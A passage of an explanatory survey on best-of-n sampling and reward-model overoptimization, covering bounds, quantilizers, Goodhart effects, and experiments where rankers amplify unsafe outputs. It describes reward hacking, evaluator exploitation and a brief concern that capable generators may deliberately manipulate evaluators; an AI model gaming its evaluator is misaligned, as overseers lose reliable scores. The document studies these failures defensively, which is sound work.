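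The error term comes from the n-fold bound. If the proxy and true scores disagree on a share d of pairs drawn from the generator, using best-of-n to supply one member of the pair can raise that share to at most nd. The coverage term reflects whether n draws are enough to imitate the expert. If no output is more than M times as likely under the expert as under the generator, a suitable selection rule fails to imitate the expert with probability about e^(−n/M), where e is now the base of natural logarithms. Keeping that probability small requires M to be somewhat smaller than n, which is where the logarithm comes from.

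The error term depends on the generator as well as the evaluator, because d is an average over pairs that the generator writes. Suppose the evaluator that ranks harmful outputs first is otherwise perfect. If the generator is harmful 1% of the time, the evaluator misranks only pairs with one harmful and one harmless output, which make up 2 × 1% × 99%, or about 2%, of all pairs. It would score 98% on a test of pairwise accuracy, but best-of-100 would still return something harmful 63% of the time. The theorem permits this because n × d is about 2, and win rates can't differ by more than 1.

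If the developer replaces the generator with one that produces harmful outputs 10% of the time, the evaluator's error rises to 18%, even though the evaluator has not changed. Likewise, training the generator to write fewer harmful outputs lowers the evaluator's measured error without correcting any of its scores.

The measure also ignores how bad a mistake is. In the disk-cleaning example, the evaluator's error is 37.5%. Of that, 28 points come from ranking script B above script A, which does little harm. Only 9.5 points come from ranking script C above the other scripts, which makes the user lose a backup.

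### Choosing the number of candidates

To see how the two terms trade off, it helps to replace missing coverage with a simpler distance between the expert and the generator. The chi-squared distance, χ², takes the ratio of the expert's probability to the generator's for each output, subtracts one, squares the result and averages it over the generator's outputs. An expert who wrote only the best eleventh of what the generator writes, in the same proportions, would be at a distance of 10. With this measure, and with constants and logarithms dropped, Sriraman and Block's bound becomes roughly

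n × d + χ²/n

Suppose d = 0.001 and χ² = 10. Going from ten candidates to a thousand raises the error term from 0.01 to 1 and lowers the coverage term from 1 to 0.01. The two terms are equal when n = √(χ²/d), which here is a hundred candidates, where each term is 0.1.

The example shows how the best n moves when d or χ² changes, but only roughly where it lies, so a developer shouldn't use it to set n. Restoring the logarithm multiplies both terms by about 7, which leaves them balanced at n = 100 but raises their total from 0.2 to 1.4. A shortfall in win rate can't exceed 1, so the bound then guarantees nothing.

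Cutting the evaluator's error tenfold moves the balance from about 100 candidates to about 316 and reduces the simplified bound from 0.2 to 0.06. Cutting the chi-squared distance tenfold reduces the bound by the same amount, but moves the balance down to about 32. A developer should therefore draw more candidates after improving the evaluator and fewer after bringing the generator closer to the expert, because leaving n unchanged would waste part of either improvement.

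Sriraman and Block also prove that no other method that samples from the generator and looks up scores can guarantee a smaller worst-case shortfall, up to constants and a logarithmic factor. Even with perfect scores, if some good outputs are M times as likely under the expert as under the generator, any such method may need on the order of M draws to find one.

### Why another analysis finds best-of-n wanting

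Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, had reached a less favourable verdict a year earlier. They measure success by the average true score of the returned output, and they measure the evaluator's error by the average squared difference between proxy and true scores, again over the generator's outputs. If s is the square root of that average and scores run from 0 to 1, their bound on the shortfall in true score is roughly

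C/n + s × √n

C measures coverage. It is the average, over the expert's outputs, of how many times more likely each one is under the expert than under the generator. With C = 10 and s = 0.01, the terms are equal at a hundred candidates, where each is 0.1. But the best possible method has a shortfall of roughly √C × s, or about 0.03. Huang and colleagues prove that in some cases no number of candidates lets best-of-n close this gap, and drawing more eventually makes the result worse.

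Their explanation is that raising n finds better outputs, but lowering it is the only protection against scoring errors. They propose a rule that separates these two effects. It sets a threshold and returns an output with a probability proportional to how far its score exceeds the threshold, so an extreme score raises an output's chance of being returned only in proportion. Once the developer sets how cautious the rule is, drawing more outputs only makes it more exact. They also find that best-of-n with a well-chosen n does about as well as any method can if no output is much more likely under the expert than under the generator.

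The two papers' results are compatible because one measures success by average true score and the other by win rate. Suppose two systems each return a bad output for 5% of requests and the same good outputs otherwise. One system's bad outputs are clumsy, while the other's wipe backups. If both kinds lose to a typical output from the generator, the systems have the same win rate, but their average true scores can differ enormously. Sriraman and Block note that the hard cases in the earlier proof depend on rare outputs that greatly affect the average score but barely affect the win rate. They prove that a small pairwise error puts no useful limit on the loss of average score. When every output is either right or wrong, the two measures are equivalent, and both papers find that well-tuned best-of-n is optimal.

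Sriraman and Block defend the win rate by arguing that people usually supply only comparisons, so a true numerical score may not exist. This argument is reasonable for essays and chat but less persuasive for safety, where a lost backup is plainly worse than a clumsy script even if nobody can say by how many points. A developer worried about rare and serious harm should give more weight to Huang and colleagues' result.

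### Errors with heavy tails

These bounds all allow for the worst arrangement of errors. How much selection actually helps depends on how often the evaluator makes very large mistakes. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) models the proxy score as the true score plus an error and examines how the average true score changes as the system accepts only outputs above a rising threshold. Best-of-n behaves similarly as n grows, because the winner comes from an ever smaller fraction of top-scoring outputs.

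If the scoring error is independent of the true score, choosing among more candidates can have two opposite outcomes. If the error has light tails, so that very large errors are extremely rare, and true scores have no upper limit, the average true score of accepted outputs rises without limit as the number of candidates grows. If the error has heavy tails, so that huge errors are only moderately rare, and the true score's tails are sufficiently lighter, the average true score falls back to what the generator achieves without any selection.

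For example, take a population where true scores follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The evaluator scores 999 outputs in 1,000 exactly right and overrates the remaining one by 10 points. Among outputs with a proxy score above 2, most are scored correctly, and the average true score is 2.3. Among outputs above 6, only about one in a million is scored correctly. The rest are ordinary outputs that the evaluator overrated, and their average true score is practically 0. An error that never exceeds 10 isn't strictly heavy-tailed, but it has the same effect over this range.

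Heavy tails also undermine a common safeguard in training, which is to penalize a model's KL divergence from its starting point. If the chance of an error above t is 1/t², the chance of an error above 10,000 is one in a hundred million. If training raises that chance to one in a thousand, the average proxy score rises by at least 10 points, while the divergence rises by only about 0.01. Best-of-n would need at least 100,000 candidates to raise the probability by the same factor of 100,000.

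To see which case applies in practice, Kwa and colleagues examined two open reward models. One was Starling 7B-alpha, whose scores for 16,000 outputs from a Llama chat model looked roughly normally distributed. Its scores for random strings of text were harder to classify. The researchers also searched for text that Starling would overrate. The best example scored 2.24, against an average of 0.33, but the Llama model would write it with a probability of about 10⁻⁵⁸², so no realistic best-of-n system would draw it. These results are mildly reassuring, but light-tailed scores don't prove light-tailed errors, and the two models are small and old.

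The independence assumption is weaker still, as Kwa and colleagues acknowledge. If a reward model overrates outputs because they flatter the user or hide a problem, its largest errors will fall on outputs that are worse than average. Selection could then push the true score below its starting point, which never happens in the limit when errors are independent of true quality.

### Quantilizers

If the danger grows with n, a developer could keep n small. An older proposal, the quantilizer, limits the selection strength directly. Jessica Taylor, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed it in 2015, and MIRI's *New paper* (2015) describes it. Most theories of rational choice have an agent take the action with the highest expected value. A quantilizer instead ranks the actions in some base distribution by expected value and picks at random from the top share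 q. If the base distribution reflects what people would do and q is 10%, the quantilizer does something that people do fairly often and that scores in their top tenth.

Its guarantee has a short proof. An action with base probability D(a) has a probability of at most D(a)/q under the quantilizer, because restricting attention to a share q of the distribution can scale up what remains by at most 1/q. Now let c(a) be any cost that is never negative, such as the damage an action does. The quantilizer's expected cost is

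Σ Q(a) × c(a) ≤ Σ (D(a)/q) × c(a) = (expected cost under the base distribution)/q

where Q(a) is the quantilizer's probability of taking action a. A quantilizer that picks from the top 10% has at most 10 times the base distribution's expected cost, and one that picks from the top 1% has at most 100 times. The designer doesn't need to know what the cost is, and the bound holds even if the ranking puts every costly action at the top.

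Taylor also proved that no rule achieves a higher expected value under the same guarantee. The guarantee must hold for every possible cost, including one that falls entirely on a single action, so no action's probability can exceed 1/q times its base probability. A quantilizer maximizes expected value within that limit by giving the best actions the highest probability allowed until the total reaches 1.

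A quantilizer's safety guarantee is useful only if the base distribution is acceptably safe. If a generator has a one-in-a-million chance of causing a disaster, a quantilizer with q = 1% keeps the chance at or below one in 10,000. If the generator's chance is one in 50, the bound exceeds 100% and guarantees nothing. A quantilizer therefore makes safety depend more on the generator and less on the evaluator, which may be worthwhile when a developer trusts the generator more than the scores.

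### Returning a random output from the top of the batch

Sriraman and Block derive the same rule by looking for a version of best-of-n that doesn't get worse as n grows. They add a penalty for straying from the generator, measured by the same excess probability that defines missing coverage. The solution is to sample from the top-scoring 1/M of the generator's outputs, which is a quantilizer with q = 1/M and the language model as its base distribution.

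In practice the system draws n candidates and returns one at random from the top n/M, rounded up. Each candidate has at most an M/n chance of being returned, and on average n × e of them are harmful, so the chance of returning a harmful one is at most M × e for every batch size. In the bound on the win-rate shortfall, the error term becomes M × d, and the number of draws appears only in an additional term, 1/n, which shrinks as n grows. A developer can therefore use more computation to draw more candidates without making the selection stricter.

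The difference is large when the evaluator ranks harmful outputs first. With e = 1%, a random output from the top tenth is harmful about 10% of the time, whether the system draws 500 candidates or 5,000, while best-of-500 returns a harmful output 99% of the time. For the disk-cleaning request, picking at random from the top two of four scripts would return C about 10% of the time, down from 19%.

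The cap can also make things worse. Suppose the harmful outputs are 1% of the generator's outputs, ranking above 90% of them and below the remaining 9%, as in the middle column of the earlier table. They make up a tenth of the top 10%, so a quantilizer with q = 10% returns one about 10% of the time, however many candidates it draws. Best-of-100 does so only 0.005% of the time, because it nearly always draws a safe output that scores higher. Quantilizing protects against an evaluator that misranks the highest-scoring outputs, but it loses much of the benefit of an evaluator that ranks them correctly. How the scores of safe and unsafe outputs overlap at the top therefore matters more than average accuracy. Softer versions of best-of-n, which favour high scores without always returning the highest, are meant as a compromise between the two methods.

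Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, tested quantilizers in three small simulated tasks, using human play as the base distribution. In one task, the true aim was for a one-legged robot to hop forward, but the proxy score rewarded leaning forward. A system trained on the proxy leaned until it fell over. In all three tasks, the quantilizers achieved a higher true score than the system trained to maximize the proxy. Compared with plain imitation of the human players, the strictest quantilizer did substantially better in the hopping task, but quantilizers did somewhat worse in the other two. Carey only approximated the quantilizers, by training networks to copy the top-scoring episodes.

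### Objections to quantilizers

The cost bound counts harm but not hidden benefits. Suppose half of the base distribution's actions do 100 units of unforeseen good and the other half do 100 units of unforeseen damage. The base distribution looks harmless on average, but a quantilizer with q = 50% might pick only from the damaging half and do 100 units of damage on average. The theorem still holds, because the base distribution's expected damage was already 50 units and the quantilizer only doubled it. But the example shows that a good average outcome is no evidence that the base distribution's expected damage is low, as the theorem's premise requires. Carey proves that if unforeseen effects can be arbitrarily good as well as arbitrarily bad, only straightforward imitation has a guaranteed minimum performance. MIRI lists this as a known weakness of quantilizers, along with poor behaviour in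 repeated games.

Repeated quantilizing is a problem because the caps multiply. If an agent makes ten choices and quantilizes each with q = 10%, a particular sequence of choices can become 10¹⁰ times as likely as under the base distribution. When the total damage is the sum of the damage from each choice, the expected total is still at most 10 times the base level. But computer commands that are individually harmless can be destructive in combination. Quantilizing over whole plans restores the cap, though the system must then generate and score many complete plans to choose one.

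An agent that aims only for a good enough result might still build a second agent that maximizes without limit, since that is an effective way to get a good result. MIRI replies that a quantilizer would rarely do this if doing so is rare in the base distribution. This works as long as q isn't too small. If people would launch such an agent once in a million attempts, a quantilizer with q = 1% would do so at most once in 10,000.

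Some critics claim that a quantilizer is equivalent to an optimizer that can output only log₂(1/q) bits, or 6.6 bits for q = 1%. They imagine a long numbered list of strategies drawn at random from the base distribution. About one strategy in every 1/q belongs to the top share q, so the first such strategy probably appears within a few times 1/q entries, and its number takes about log₂(1/q) bits to write down. An optimizer limited to that many bits, plus a fixed allowance, can therefore match the quantilizer. Conversely, if the base distribution consists of random programs, any strategy that takes b bits to describe makes up roughly 2⁻ᵇ of it, and a quantilizer with q that small will do at least as well as the best such strategy. The critics conclude that quantilizing is no safer than restricting an AI's output, which safety researchers had already considered and found inadequate.

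The counting is correct, but an optimizer that picks the best of 1/q random draws is doing best-of-n with n = 1/q, so the n-fold bound already limits the harm it can do, averaged over the possible lists. The danger depends on where the list comes from. Nearly all random programs are useless, so a quantilizer choosing among them needs a tiny q to accomplish anything, and its bound on harm is then too loose to be useful. If the list comes from a model of careful human work, 6.6 bits are only enough to choose among about a hundred things that a careful person might have done.

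## Experiments on over-optimizing a reward model

The bounds on best-of-n don't show how soon a real reward model starts to pick worse outputs as n grows. Measuring this takes many true scores, which would be very expensive to get from people. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, avoided this cost by using a large reward model in place of people. Several later experiments copy their design.

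### A reward model in place of people

The stand-in, called the gold model, had 6 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model, a rough measure of its size), and its score counted as the true score. Gao and colleagues had a generator write pairs of answers to the same prompt and marked the answer the gold model scored higher as preferred. They collected 100,000 comparisons, held back a tenth for testing, and trained smaller reward models on the rest. These proxies had 3 million to 3 billion parameters. In most experiments, the generator was a 1.2-billion-parameter version of GPT-3 that had been trained on human-written answers.

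For best-of-n, they drew up to 60,000 answers, took the one the proxy scored highest, and looked up its gold score. They also trained the generator by reinforcement learning, which repeatedly adjusts a model so that its outputs score higher. With both methods, the gold score rose and then fell, even though the proxy score kept rising.

### The shape of the decline

Gao and colleagues plotted the gold score against d, the square root of the KL divergence from the initial generator. For best-of-n they used the formula log n − (n − 1)/n for the divergence, so d is about 1.2 for ten candidates and 2.4 for a thousand. They shifted and scaled the gold scores so that the initial generator's outputs average 0 with a standard deviation of 1. Two simple curves fitted the results:

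best-of-n: gold score = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: gold score = d(α − β log d)

Each proxy and method has its own α and β. For best-of-n, α is how fast the gold score rises at first, and β controls how strongly the βd² term reduces it. The gold score, αd − βd², peaks at α²/(4β) when d = α/(2β), and falls back to the generator's average at d = α/β.

Gao and colleagues plot their coefficients but don't print the values, so the table uses invented ones, α = 0.8 and β = 0.2.

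| Candidates drawn | d | Gold score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 1.18 | 0.67 |
| 147 | 2.00 | 0.80 (peak) |
| 1,000 | 2.43 | 0.76 |
| 60,000 | 3.16 | 0.53 |

With these numbers, overshooting the peak does little harm. A developer who draws a thousand candidates instead of 147 loses only 0.04, and the gain doesn't disappear entirely until about 24 million candidates. But the position of the peak is very sensitive to β. Cutting β by a fifth, to 0.16, moves the peak from 147 candidates to about 1,400, because log n at the peak grows with the square of α/β. The best n for one evaluator is therefore a poor guide to the best n for a slightly better one.

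Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula when they had data only up to 1,000 candidates, and it then predicted the results up to 60,000.

The reinforcement learning curve peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1). The formula can't be right very close to d = 0, where the curve's slope is infinite. Reinforcement learning also needs much more divergence than best-of-n to reach the same gold score, so Gao and colleagues advise against using divergence to compare the two methods. When the gold score is plotted against the proxy score instead, the two methods look much more alike, though reinforcement learning reaches a somewhat higher peak. Adding a penalty on divergence had about the same effect as stopping training earlier.

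Ordinary noise in the scores can't explain the decline. If the errors are independent of the true score and have light tails, selecting for a high proxy score keeps raising the true score. When the true score and the noise are both normally distributed, the true score rises by a fixed fraction of the rise in the proxy score, equal to the variance of the true score divided by the sum of the two variances. Gao and colleagues attribute most of the decline to outputs unlike those the proxy was trained on. For example, if longer answers were always better in the training comparisons, the proxy may keep rewarding length well after it stops helping.

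### Changing the evaluator and changing the generator

Gao and colleagues also varied the two components separately.

| What they changed | Range | What happened to the gold score |
|---|---|---|
| Size of the reward model | 3 million to 3 billion parameters | Larger models gave a higher peak and a smaller β |
| Comparisons used to train it | From under 2,000 upwards | Almost no gain below about 2,000; above that, higher scores and less decline |
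| Size of the generator | 1.2 or 6 billion parameters | The larger one started higher and gained less, but peaked at almost the same d |

The gap between proxy and gold scores, which shows how far selection has exploited the proxy's mistakes, was also almost the same for both generators. For best-of-n, the same d means the same number of candidates, so using the larger generator did not make the decline start earlier or later.

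The evaluator must be why the gold score declines at all. If the gold model had chosen the answers, drawing more candidates could only have raised that score. The experiment adds the finding that the timing of the decline depended on the evaluator and hardly at all on which of the two generators wrote the answers.

This is weaker evidence about generators than it may look. The largest reward model was a thousand times the size of the smallest, but the larger generator was only five times the size of the smaller. Both generators belonged to the GPT-3 series and had learned from the same human-written answers, so they may well have written similar kinds of bad answers. Gao and colleagues varied how capable the generator was, not how often it wrote something harmful. An average gold score could also hide a rare disastrous answer.

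Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, measured the effect of the evaluator's training data more precisely than earlier work. They trained proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on up to 300,000 comparisons labeled by a gold model with 70 billion parameters. They found that the gain in gold score grows roughly with the square root of either the divergence or log M, whichever is smaller, where M is the number of comparisons. This law explained at least 97% of the variation in their results.

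The limit exists because M comparisons involve at most 2M different answers, and a system that has learned only from them has no information about any other answer. It can't do better than picking the best of 2M random draws, and in Aouad and colleagues' model the best score grows only with the square root of log M. Going from 3,000 comparisons to 300,000 raises this square root by about a quarter. They recommend letting the divergence grow in step with log M, which for best-of-n means increasing the number of candidates roughly in proportion to the number of comparisons.

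Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, varied the sizes of the generator and the judge more evenly. They used model judges to train generators on creative writing instead of using best-of-n. The judges had 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, the generators had 0.6 to 8 billion, and a gold judge with 32 billion rated the results. With a 4-billion-parameter generator and judges that gave verdicts without written reasoning, the results kept improving as the judge grew, even past the size of the generator.

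### What a gold model cannot reveal

One of Gao and colleagues' examples shows the main weakness of the design. The prompt was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?", and a proxy with 12 million parameters chose the answers. Best-of-10 returned "A sponge", with a gold score of 0.48. Best-of-100 returned a sentence about a tornado, with a gold score of −0.34. Best-of-30,000 returned an answer about a pothole that lets water in and damages passing vehicles, with a gold score of 0.55. Most people would prefer the sponge to the pothole, but the experiment can't detect that disagreement because it uses the gold score as its standard.

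The proxies also inherit these errors, because they are trained on the gold model's labels. If the gold model overrates long answers, a proxy that also overrates them will appear correct. By human standards, quality could therefore decline earlier or more steeply than the curves suggest. Gao and colleagues identify this mismatch between the gold labels and what people want as the main limitation of their work. The mismatch may be large. Raychev and colleagues' gold judge agreed with the ordering implied by readers' votes on 79% of held-out pairs of stories, and votes are only a rough guide to quality.

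Gao and colleagues also expected their curves not to reflect deliberate manipulation of the evaluator, because their generators weren't capable enough to attempt it. They warn that the pattern may not hold for models that can. The later experiments described here don't show whether it does, since none of their generators has more than 8 billion parameters.

### Soft best-of-n

If the true score rises and then falls, a developer would like to stop near the peak. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues, 2025) studies how to find it. In the paper's simplest example, u is the share of the generator's outputs that the proxy scores below a given output, and the true score is proportional to u¹²(1 − u). The best outputs are at about the 92nd percentile of the proxy's ranking, and the true score falls to zero at the very top.

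When best-of-n chooses from n candidates, the rank u of the output it returns has density n × uⁿ⁻¹, so the output's average true score is proportional to n/((n + 12)(n + 13)). The average is largest when n² = 12 × 13, so n is between 12 and 13. If the best possible output has a true score of 1, the average is 0.19 for one candidate, 0.68 for 12 and 0.32 for 80.

As n grows, the average true score under best-of-n can change direction more than once, although Khalaf and colleagues state a theorem that it does so at most once. Suppose 10% of outputs are harmful and the proxy ranks them above half of all outputs but below the other 40%, while another 0.01% are harmful and rank highest of all. Best-of-n then returns something harmful 10% of the time with one candidate, 11% with two, 0.6% with ten and 63% with 10,000. If harmless outputs have a true score of 1 and harmful ones 0, the average falls,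 rises and falls again. The theorem's conclusion is guaranteed when the true score itself changes direction only once as the proxy's ranking rises, as in the example with u¹²(1 − u). A developer searching for the best n should therefore check the whole curve and not stop at the first turning point.

Their main remedy is soft best-of-n, which draws n candidates and picks one at random, with higher-scoring candidates more likely to win. Candidate i, with proxy score rᵢ, has probability

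exp(λrᵢ) / (exp(λr₁) + … + exp(λrₙ))

At λ = 0 every candidate is equally likely, and as λ grows the rule approaches ordinary best-of-n. For the four disk-cleaning scripts, setting λ = 1 lowers the chance of returning script C, which deletes the backup, from 100% to 58%. Scripts A and B together account for nearly all of the remaining 42%.

Khalaf and colleagues first tested this on 60,000 summaries of a single Reddit post, after reversing the order of the top-scoring summaries in the proxy's ranking. Even when they reversed only the top 5%, soft best-of-n with a well-chosen λ beat ordinary best-of-n by about 10% when there were roughly 50 or more candidates.

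In their more realistic test, a Pythia model with 1.4 billion parameters generated 12,600 answers to each of 800 general instructions. The proxies were Pythia models with 44 million parameters, trained on 10,000 to 80,000 comparisons labeled by AlpacaRM, a reward model that had learned from human preferences. In half the settings, the researchers added random errors to 25% of the labels.

No single n, the number of answers drawn, was best across these runs. In some runs, the gold score rose and then fell as n increased. In others it fell from the start, so the best choice was to draw one answer and ignore the proxy. In a few it fell or stayed flat at first and rose only at large n. The noisy labels made the declines worse.

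Where the score rose and then fell, soft best-of-n reached about the same peak as ordinary best-of-n and stayed nearly level as n grew further. It mainly protects a developer who has drawn too many candidates, and would help little if the developer already knew the best n. Finding the right λ, like finding the right n, requires true scores for a sample of outputs. Khalaf and colleagues suggest getting these scores from a stronger but more expensive evaluator, whose errors would then affect the result.

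### Penalizing unfamiliar answers

If a reward model's worst errors occur on outputs unlike those it was trained on, a system could lower the scores of such outputs. Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, do this by training a second, usually smaller network to reproduce the reward model's internal representation of ordinary answers from the generator. This network reproduces the representation closely for familiar kinds of answers, but tends to make large errors on unusual ones. The system subtracts a multiple of this error from the reward model's score and returns the answer with the highest result. Training the second network requires prompts and sampled answers, but no labels.

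The generator was Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small open model, and the main reward model was OASST, which is also open. The tasks were school mathematics (GSM8K), harder competition mathematics (MATH-500) and difficult reasoning questions (BigBench-Hard). Yu and colleagues trained the second network only on GSM8K and sampled up to 512 candidate answers per question. The table shows the highest accuracy reached at any number of candidates, followed by the accuracy at 512.

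| Task | Reward model alone | Familiarity alone | Both combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 79.3%, then 71.5% | 81.3%, then 80.3% | 82.6%, then 81.1% |
| MATH-500 | 11.5%, then 8.5% | 13.6%, then 11.9% | 12.3%, then 10.1% |
| BigBench-Hard | 17.3%, then 1.7% | 22.9%, then 22.1% | 18.5%, then 11.0% |

With the reward model alone, accuracy on all three tasks peaked before 512 candidates and then fell. With the combined score, final accuracy on GSM8K was higher than that peak. On the two harder tasks, returning the most familiar answer worked better than any method that used the reward model's scores. On BigBench-Hard with 512 candidates, it raised accuracy from 1.7% to 22.1% with the same generator.

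One error the penalty corrected was on a question about how much more laundry one person does than another. Out of 1,000 answers, the reward model gave the top rank to a long, step-by-step solution that halved the wrong person's laundry and got 50 pounds instead of 100. The combined score ranked it 996th. That solution also lacked the required format for the final answer, and Yu and colleagues note that their method favours answers in the expected format. Some of the improvement may therefore come from a preference for properly formatted answers, which would help less on tasks without a fixed format.

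The penalty also relies on the generator's typical answers being good. If the generator often wrote scripts that delete backups, such scripts would be familiar, and the penalty would not affect them. The method therefore suits a system with a sound generator and an evaluator that fails on unusual outputs. Yu and colleagues expect it to work on safety tasks too, but their experiments cover only questions with a known right answer.

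### Whether the best reward model depends on the generator

A reward model's accuracy depends on whose outputs it scores, so the top model in a public ranking may not be the best one for a given system. In *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained five reward models, varying how many of the training comparisons came from the generator they would later score. The model trained entirely on that generator's outputs correctly ranked 66.0% of the generator's pairs and 63.0% of pairs from a public dataset. The model trained entirely on the public dataset correctly ranked 58.7% of the generator's pairs and 76.2% of the public ones. A test on the public dataset would therefore have ranked the second model higher, even though it was less accurate on this generator's outputs.

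Reinforcement learning also depends on how much the reward model's scores vary across the outputs the generator is likely to write. If the scores are almost the same, the generator improves very slowly, even when the ranking is perfect. Razin and colleagues prove that the same reward model can therefore train one generator quickly and another extremely slowly. When they trained several small generators with four public reward models, the reward model that gave the best result depended on the generator. The spread of the scores doesn't affect best-of-n, which uses only their order. Razin and colleagues also show that a perfectly accurate reward model is always optimal for best-of-n.

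In *RewardBench 2*, Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) compared best-of-n and reinforcement learning directly. On most of their benchmark's 1,865 prompts, a reward model has to find the one right answer among four. They then used 113 reward models to choose among 16 candidates on seven other sets of tasks. A reward model's benchmark score had a correlation of 0.87 with its average result on those tasks. But all the candidates came from a single generator, Tulu 3 8B SFT, so this doesn't show whether the same reward models would do best with another generator.

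The benchmark was a much poorer guide to results with reinforcement learning. Malik and colleagues trained the same generator with 17 of the reward models, and some of those with the highest benchmark scores barely improved it. The clearest pattern was that a reward model worked badly if it was built from a model with a different training history from the generator's. This was true even of reward models built from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, which comes from the same base model as the Tulu generator.

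Raychev and colleagues also found that a more accurate judge can be less useful for training. Judges that reasoned in writing before giving a verdict were more accurate on human-written stories than judges that answered at once. Yet in seven of eight matched settings, the generator reached a higher peak rating when trained with the judge that answered at once. When the generator and judge each had 4 billion parameters, the generator trained with that judge peaked at 961 on a chess-style rating. The one trained with the reasoning judge peaked at 803 and then fell to 501. The two kinds of judge were also trained by different methods, so written reasoning may not be the cause.

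In these training experiments, the generator changes as it learns, so the reward model ends up scoring outputs unlike those it was tested on. In best-of-n, the generator stays fixed, so a developer can test each reward model on that generator's outputs, with as many candidates as the finished system will draw.

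## Experiments that trace harmful outputs to the generator, the filter or the ranker

In the overoptimization experiments, researchers swapped reward models but measured average quality, not harm. Others have swapped filters, rankers and generators and counted harmful outputs. If they keep everything else the same, including the individual candidates, any change in the count comes from the component they replaced.

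### Contamination and amplification

Wachi and colleagues study constrained best-of-n, which draws n candidates, discards those that a safety filter rejects, and returns the highest-scoring one that remains. The system returns something unsafe only if the filter passes an unsafe candidate, which they call contamination, and the ranker scores that candidate above every safe one that passed. If the ranker picks unsafe candidates more often than a random choice among the accepted ones would, they call the increase amplification. In the odds formula, the generator and filter set the odds that a random accepted candidate is harmful, and the ranker then raises or lowers those odds.

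In a large batch, the outcome depends on the tails of the two score distributions, meaning how often safe and unsafe candidates get extremely high scores. Pick any score t. If an accepted unsafe candidate scores above t and no accepted safe one does, the system must return something unsafe. Let a be the average number of accepted safe candidates above t in a batch of n, and let b be the average number of accepted unsafe ones. Wachi and colleagues prove that if a is below 1,

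chance of an unsafe output ≥ (1 − a) × (1 − e^(−b))

The first factor is a lower limit on the chance that no safe candidate exceeds t. The second is a lower limit on the chance that at least one unsafe candidate exceeds t when no safe one does. Reversing the roles gives an upper limit of b + e^(−a).

For a fixed t, a and b both grow with n, so a larger batch can make harm more or less likely. If the unsafe candidates have the heavier tail, then for large n there is some t that several unsafe candidates exceed and safe ones almost never reach, so harm becomes nearly certain. If the safe candidates have the heavier tail, harm becomes very rare.

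A filter and a ranker can be accurate on average and still let an unsafe output through. In one example, both misjudge a single unsafe output, which the generator produces with probability ε. As ε shrinks, the average errors of both evaluators shrink towards zero, but about 3/ε draws are still enough to return the unsafe output 95% of the time. If ε is one in 10,000, that is about 30,000 draws.

### A system with three kinds of output

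Wachi and colleagues first simulated a system whose generator produced three kinds of output. The proxy score was the true score plus a normally distributed error.

| Kind of output | Share of draws | True score | Standard deviation of the error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe, passes the filter | 39% | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Unsafe, passes the filter | 1% | 0.2 | 1.0 |
| Rejected by the filter | 60% | 0.5 | 0.2 |

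On average, this ranker correctly scores unsafe outputs well below safe ones, but its errors are five times as large on the unsafe ones. When the system drew one candidate, 2.3% of the outputs it returned were unsafe. When it drew 8,192, 99.96% were unsafe, and the average true score fell from 0.79 to 0.20.

A batch of 8,192 contains about 3,195 accepted safe candidates and only about 82 accepted unsafe ones, but the best unsafe candidate typically scores about 2.6, compared with about 1.5 for the best safe one. At t = 1.7, a is about 0.01 and b is about 5.5, so the lower limit guarantees an unsafe output at least 98% of the time. Much smaller batches are also dangerous. Under the same model, the unsafe share is about 14% with 100 candidates and 69% with 1,000.

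Three controls isolated the cause. When the system chose at random among the accepted candidates, the unsafe share stayed near its starting level, however many candidates it drew. When the researchers made the ranker's errors on unsafe outputs as small as its errors on safe ones, the unsafe share fell to zero by 32 candidates. When they removed the unsafe outputs that passed the filter, the system returned nothing unsafe at any batch size. The same 1% contamination could therefore disappear or come to dominate the outputs as the batch grew, depending on the ranker's errors.

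### Swapping the ranker and the filter

The same researchers then tested real models. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open model, wrote 256 responses to each of 714 prompts from three public sets of harmful requests. The filter was Llama Guard 3, Meta's safety classifier, and a response passed if its estimated chance of being safe was at least 95%. The researchers used two open reward models, Beaver and Skywork, in turn as the ranker. A separate model, the HarmBench classifier, supplied the safety labels.

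When Beaver ranked the candidates, the unsafe share of returned responses rose from 9.1% with one candidate to 13.4% with 256. When Skywork ranked the same candidates after the same filter, the share fell to 6.8%. The table splits each figure by the two ways an unsafe response can be selected. The parts don't add up exactly because of rounding.

| | One candidate | 256 candidates, Beaver | 256 candidates, Skywork |
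|---|---|---|---|
| No safe candidate passed the filter | 9.1% | 1.6% | 1.6% |
| An unsafe candidate outscored a safe one | 0% | 11.7% | 5.3% |
| All unsafe responses | 9.1% | 13.4% | 6.8% |

With only one candidate, the ranker has nothing to choose between. Drawing more candidates nearly always produced at least one safe response, so a ranker that always put a safe response first would have cut the unsafe share to 1.6%. Ranking with Beaver did not achieve this reduction. Among accepted responses, unsafe ones had the heavier tail of high scores under Beaver, whereas safe ones had it under Skywork.

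A perfect ranker would therefore have prevented nearly nine-tenths of the unsafe responses that Beaver picked. A harmless generator would have prevented all of them, and so would a perfect filter, since the system may return nothing. The counterfactual claims still don't single out one component. But the swap does provide evidence about the claim on repair, because replacing Beaver with another available reward model halved the unsafe share at 256 candidates without changing the generator or the filter.

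Replacing the filter made less difference than replacing the ranker. Wachi and colleagues restored Beaver as the ranker and replaced Llama Guard with ShieldGemma, a smaller classifier from Google. They set ShieldGemma's threshold so that both filters passed about the same share of responses on separate prompts. The unsafe share was 12.1% with one candidate and 14.8% with 256. At 256 candidates, swapping the filter changed the result by 1.4 percentage points, and swapping the ranker changed it by 6.6. This compares only two filters of similar strictness, so it doesn't show that filters matter less in general. In 35% of the batches where both safe and unsafe responses passed ShieldGemma, Beaver gave the top score to an unsafe one.

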